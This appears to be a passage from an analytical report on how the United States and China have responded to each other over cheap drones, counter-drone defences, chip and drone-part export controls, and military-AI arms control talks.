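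Small, cheap drones have undermined more of the argument. The researchers treated heavy losses as a sign that drones do not favour the attacker, which makes sense for aircraft worth millions of dollars. But an army that launches thousands of Shaheds expects to lose most of them. Russia did in October 2026, and about 1,600 still got through. The researchers also observed that weaker sides did not turn to drones when they were losing, but Ukraine, which has the smaller army, now builds millions of them. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, concludes that cheap drones in large numbers have changed how armies concentrate force, and expects production to accelerate.

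Large-scale drone attacks have not ended the competition between concealment and detection. Self-guided drones evade radio detectors, and Russia's small Parodiya decoys do the same job as the An-2 aircraft that Azerbaijan used to draw Armenian fire in 2020, but are cheap enough to send with every raid. The biggest change is in the time available to respond. Armenia could not fix its defences during the 44-day war, while drone makers in Ukraine can send out new software within days.

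Automated defences could make the Azerbaijani trick easier to repeat. A system that switches on its radar or fires whenever it detects something resembling an attacker will reveal its position to anyone who can afford decoys. The crews in Libya learned to keep their radars off, but software will do so only if its designers have anticipated the trick or its operators can override it.

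## How the United States and China have responded to each other

In 1943, German defences began adapting within days to the foil that British bombers dropped over Hamburg to confuse radar. The nearest equivalent between the United States and China began on 28 August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* quotes a speech in which Hicks said the purpose was to overcome China's advantage in mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." Replicator was therefore a response to China's production of ships and missiles, and had little to do with Chinese AI.

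### China's reaction to Replicator

Replicator turned out much smaller than the speech suggested. The Pentagon planned a modest budget of $1 billion for its first two years (Robertson, 2024). The exact number of machines fielded is secret, but DroneXL (2026), citing a Washington Times review, says the Pentagon seems to have fielded hundreds by the August 2025 deadline instead of thousands.

*Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, found that Chinese officials and analysts reacted in very different ways to Replicator and the related plan to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". China's defence ministry spokesman said that Americans who advocate the plan "should prepare to burn in hell", and the leading military media outlet called the United States a paper tiger. But many Chinese military experts took the plan seriously and saw large numbers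 of cheap drones as a key to future war. They suggested developing shipborne lasers, improving intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacking American supply lines. Some suspected the plan was also a ploy to make China spend heavily on defence.

There is less evidence that the PLA acted on these suggestions. *Rethinking Denial* (Rinaldi and Vartanian, 2025), a study for the US Army War College, describes why the PLA would want lasers. Its missiles cost too much to use on cheap drones, and its jammers become less useful as drones become more autonomous. In one 2024 exercise, its anti-aircraft guns were only 40 percent effective against drones. Chinese analysts put the cost of a laser shot at about one dollar. Rinaldi and Vartanian think that if the PLA fields lasers of 50 and 100 kilowatts within five to ten years, the hellscape plan will be in trouble.

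However, China was interested in these lasers before American officials announced Replicator or spoke of a "hellscape." In November 2018, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published an article on the LW-30, a 30-kilowatt mobile laser, in which an expert suggested deploying it in Tibet. In 2022, researchers in Xi'an tested three vehicle-mounted lasers against six drones, though a test with two drones per laser is weak evidence of how they would perform against a swarm of hundreds. Replicator may have increased the PLA's demand for such lasers, but nobody outside China knows how many the PLA has bought.

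An American reaction to Chinese defences is harder to find. Ukraine's experience suggests that the Pentagon would react to Chinese jammers by buying more drones that can work without a radio link. But Replicator called for autonomous machines from the beginning, and American officials have since usually given other reasons for buying more.

### What drives American spending

The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for what it calls drone dominance in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The request includes $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for stopping them, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion for machines that work together and $4.3 billion for staff and institutions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The table compares this with the previous year's request, as given in DefenseScoop's *DOD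 moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

| | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2027 request | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems and related spending | $13.4 billion | $39.2 billion | 2.9 times |
| Counter-drone systems | $3.1 billion | $14.4 billion | 4.6 times |

The categories do not match exactly, and another $21 billion in the 2027 request covers munitions, some counter-drone technology and advanced aircraft. With that money included, the 2027 total is about 4.5 times the 2026 figures in the table. The War Department says the total would triple, so it must be counting more money for 2026. By any of these measures, counter-drone spending is rising at least as fast as drone spending.

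Congress may approve far less than the roughly $74 billion requested. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $2 billion for JIATF-401 and an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That is about a twelfth of the request, although the committee may not count the same items. The administration asked for much of its defence increase as one-time money through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure. The committee objects in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that lasting progress needs steady annual funding. In October Hegseth asked for roughly another $50 billion through reconciliation to expand production of autonomous systems.

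Officials mostly justify this spending by pointing to Ukraine. At the April 2026 budget briefing, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said that drones and counter-drone equipment now change within weeks, and that American forces needed to learn from Ukraine's use of drones against drones. Hegseth also cited Ukraine when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants the command to exist by 1 October 2027. Neither news report mentions China.

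Attacks on American forces in the Middle East were probably the main reason for the first big push on counter-drone systems. Soon after the Tower 22 attack in January 2024, Hicks said in an interview published by a16z, a venture capital firm, that it was about the 165th attack on American forces and that most had used drones. That September the Pentagon announced that Replicator's second round would focus on defence against small drones (Albon, 2024, *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push*). Drone sightings over bases in the United States added to the pressure.

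The industry also has an interest in higher spending. Hegseth appointed Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, which supplies software to JIATF-401, to help lead a project on the future of warfare. The Army plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each, and wants companies outside the traditional defence industry to supply many of them.

China still figures in American planning. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military said that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The Senate bill has $1 billion for security partnerships that include Taiwan and the Philippines, and $500 million for passive defences against drones at bases. But the National Defense Strategy of January 2026 put defending the American homeland first and deterring China second. The 2022 strategy had also listed the homeland first,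 but it described the threat to the homeland mainly as coming from China. Spending on drones and counter-drone systems rose steeply in the same year that China became a lower priority, which is hard to explain if China was the main cause of the increase.

Beijing does not seem reassured that Washington has lowered China's priority. Morris, Gao and Cheng, in *PLA Watch*, describe a PLA Daily commentary on the White House's separate National Security Strategy of late 2025. The commentator dismissed the strategy's apparent restraint and wrote that Washington was "clenching its fist" to strike harder at what mattered most.

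China announced a 7.2 percent increase in its defence budget in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, but it does not publish separate totals for drones, jammers or lasers, so there are no Chinese figures to compare with the American ones. The overall budget could have grown at this steady rate with or without a large shift towards counter-drone weapons.

### Smaller wars as proving grounds

The influence of the war in Ukraine on American budgets fits an argument by Kempkey and colleagues about how smaller wars affect great powers. The first of their two claims, which they consider close to certain, is that armies develop AI weapons faster in these wars and that the weapons then spread. Ukraine's Avengers software, for example, scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry Nvidia computing modules to recognise targets in the last part of their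 flight.

Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a learning community whose members share battlefield experience and help each other avoid sanctions. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Russia uses Iranian drone designs in Ukraine, and lessons from their use are built into systems that Iran later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Chinese planners can therefore learn about American-made defences without fighting the United States.

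Kempkey and colleagues are much less sure of the second claim, that this makes a war between great powers more likely. They rely partly on Jervis's point about weapons that favour attack, and add that faster weapons leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Past arms races were most dangerous between countries that were already rivals, as the United States and China are.

But Kempkey and colleagues also give several reasons for doubt. The war in Ukraine may show that cheap drones favour defenders, since massed armoured attacks now bring ruinous losses. The researcher Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that "arms race" is the wrong label, because AI is a general technology and countries still spent relatively little on its military uses. The spending part of his argument looks weaker after a request for $53.6 billion. Kempkey and colleagues also accept that much of the investment in autonomous systems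 may have little to do with any particular war. They conclude that smaller wars will probably intensify the competition, but that the added risk of a great-power war is uncertain and possibly modest.

The first claim matters more for counter-AI. If both countries copy what works in Ukraine, their forces will become similar even if neither pays much attention to the other. An observer who saw both buying interceptor drones in 2026 might wrongly conclude that they were responding to each other rather than learning from the same war.

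### Limits on chips and drone parts

The two countries respond to each other most openly through trade. The United States restricts what China can buy to train and run AI, and China restricts parts that American companies need to build drones.

| Date | Country | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment |
| 2023 | China | Begins to restrict exports of some drones and parts |
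| September 2024 | China | Changes the rules for infrared cameras and targeting lasers, and ends temporary controls on some consumer drones |
| Late 2025 | United States | Lets Nvidia seek licences to sell its H200 chip to China |
| 22 June 2026 | China | Bans exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations |
| 30 June 2026 | China | Requires more customs information for drones, parts and civilian anti-drone systems |
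| 5 August 2026 | China | Reviews every export of controlled drone goods to the United States case by case |
| 13 August 2026 | United States | Eases its own controls on drone exports |
| 18 November 2026 | China | Requires licences for a revised list of drones, parts, software and technology |

China's August tightening of drone export controls looks like retaliation for US trade sanctions. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) gives the commerce ministry's official reasons as national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation. But CNA's *China announces 'countermeasures' after US trade sanctions* (2026) reports that China announced the controls together with the blacklisting of six American companies, in response to the sanctions. Neither report connects the controls to American counter-drone weapons.

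China's export controls still affect American drone programmes. In June, China added ten American organisations to its control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal (Xinhua, *China adds 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). McNabb (2026), in *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, notes that American manufacturers were already adapting to changes in their own government's rules. China is a key supplier of motors, batteries, cameras and control systems, so slow licensing could delay interceptor drones as well as attack drones. The obvious American response is to build more of these parts at home, which would also increase the country's capacity to build drones.

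China's commerce ministry issued the November rules jointly with the customs and military authorities, according to DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026). The rules cannot be aimed only at the United States. They also cover parts that Russia uses in its Shahed-type drones, and Ukraine welcomed them, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). However, Vivdych (2026) notes in *Licensed, not banned* that a licence requirement still lets officials approve sales to Russia. In December 2024, a commerce ministry spokesman told reporters that China opposes the use of civilian drones for "non-peaceful purposes", according to Global Times. The share of Chinese electronics in Russian drones suggests that officials have not enforced that position strictly.

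American chip limits come closer to counter-AI because they are meant to deny an adversary computing power. When the Commerce Department introduced them in 2022, it said China was using advanced chips to make faster and more accurate military decisions and to improve its autonomous weapons. But the limits slow the growth of China's computing power without making any existing system fail.

U.S. chip controls caused friction and shortages but did not cut off the Chinese military's access to American chips. The research company WireScreen found Nvidia chips in PLA purchasing records after successive rounds of restrictions. According to Costello, military buyers used shell companies and rented computing services, and the records often disguised American chips inside "domestic" Chinese servers. Billman cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 American-made chips into China in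 2024.

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia responded that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than appear in the military records. This is a reasonable point about the largest models, but it is much less reassuring about software that recognises tanks or steers a drone, which needs far less computing power to train and can run on a small module.

PLA purchases have directly influenced the American debate. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* used CSET's collection of PLA requests to argue for tighter limits, just before a House committee discussed a package of bills on the subject. This is one of the clearest cases of evidence about Chinese military AI feeding into a proposed American countermeasure. But the government had loosened the rules months earlier by allowing H200 sales,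 a decision in which Nvidia had a large commercial interest. American policy moved in both directions within half a year, while the PLA's demand for chips probably changed little.

### What the two governments have agreed

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the only specific commitment on military AI between the two countries. The two leaders also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

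The commitment in the Lima statement covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. A president could keep full control of the launch order while relying on software to interpret satellite images of an apparent attack. The statement does not prohibit the other country from corrupting those images, so the president might decide based on false evidence.

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation used the meeting to protest against American restrictions on its AI industry, so American limits on chips were already interfering with talks on risk. By the end of 2025, the two governments had not announced a second round. In February 2026, neither country joined the 35 governments that signed a declaration on military AI at an international summit in Spain.

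China officially favours restraint in general terms. In a paper submitted to the United Nations in December 2021, it urged countries not to use military AI to seek absolute military advantage. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control, the first in two decades, has far more on military AI than the previous one. Morris and colleagues observe that the Chinese government still rejects arms races in words while presenting the modernisation of its nuclear forces as necessary for stability. American officials also describe their drone spending as protection, so neither government is likely to believe the other's account of itself.

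### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they assigned a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Much of its drafting has followed an approach that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the others.

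Since 2018, China has supported a ban on the use of autonomous weapons, but only under a very narrow definition. The ban would cover only weapons that are lethal, work without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately and can expand their own abilities by learning. Hardly any weapon that an army would want meets all five conditions. An attack drone that chooses its own targets would not be covered if its operator could call it back.

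The United States has preferred voluntary commitments to a new treaty. In December 2023 it voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. In November 2025 the United States voted against a later resolution in the assembly's disarmament committee.

These negotiations are about weapons that use force, so they leave out most counter-AI tools, such as poisoned datasets, decoys and jammers, which do not choose or attack targets. But jamming could make any agreement harder to keep. If the rules require that an operator can stop a weapon after launch, the weapon needs a working link to the operator, which the enemy has every reason to jam. An army could comply only by programming its drones to abort when they lose contact, which would let the enemy defeat them by jamming, the cheapest countermeasure available.

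### Could an agreement cover counter-AI?

Nuclear warning and command is the most promising subject for an agreement, because neither country gains if the other wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that the United States, China and Russia agree not to hack one another's nuclear command systems. His proposal was about cyberattacks in general, but it would also cover attacks on the AI inside those systems.

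A promise not to disable the other country's warning networks is hard to check. A hacker who enters a network to spy on it has already done much of the work needed to disable it, and the victim cannot easily tell which the hacker intended.

Fujimoto and Benz suspect that formal limits on military AI would be premature. Private companies are developing the technology, it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, and governments are still working out what they want from it. They point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons.

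A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is an especially good model for counter-AI. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile warning systems or related communications if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. China was not a party. A similar agreement between the United States and China would not require inspectors or a definition of AI. A country that noticed its sensors behaving strangely would call the other and ask why. But the call would reveal to an attacker that its interference was working, so a government would call only if it feared accidental nuclear war more than it valued keeping that secret.
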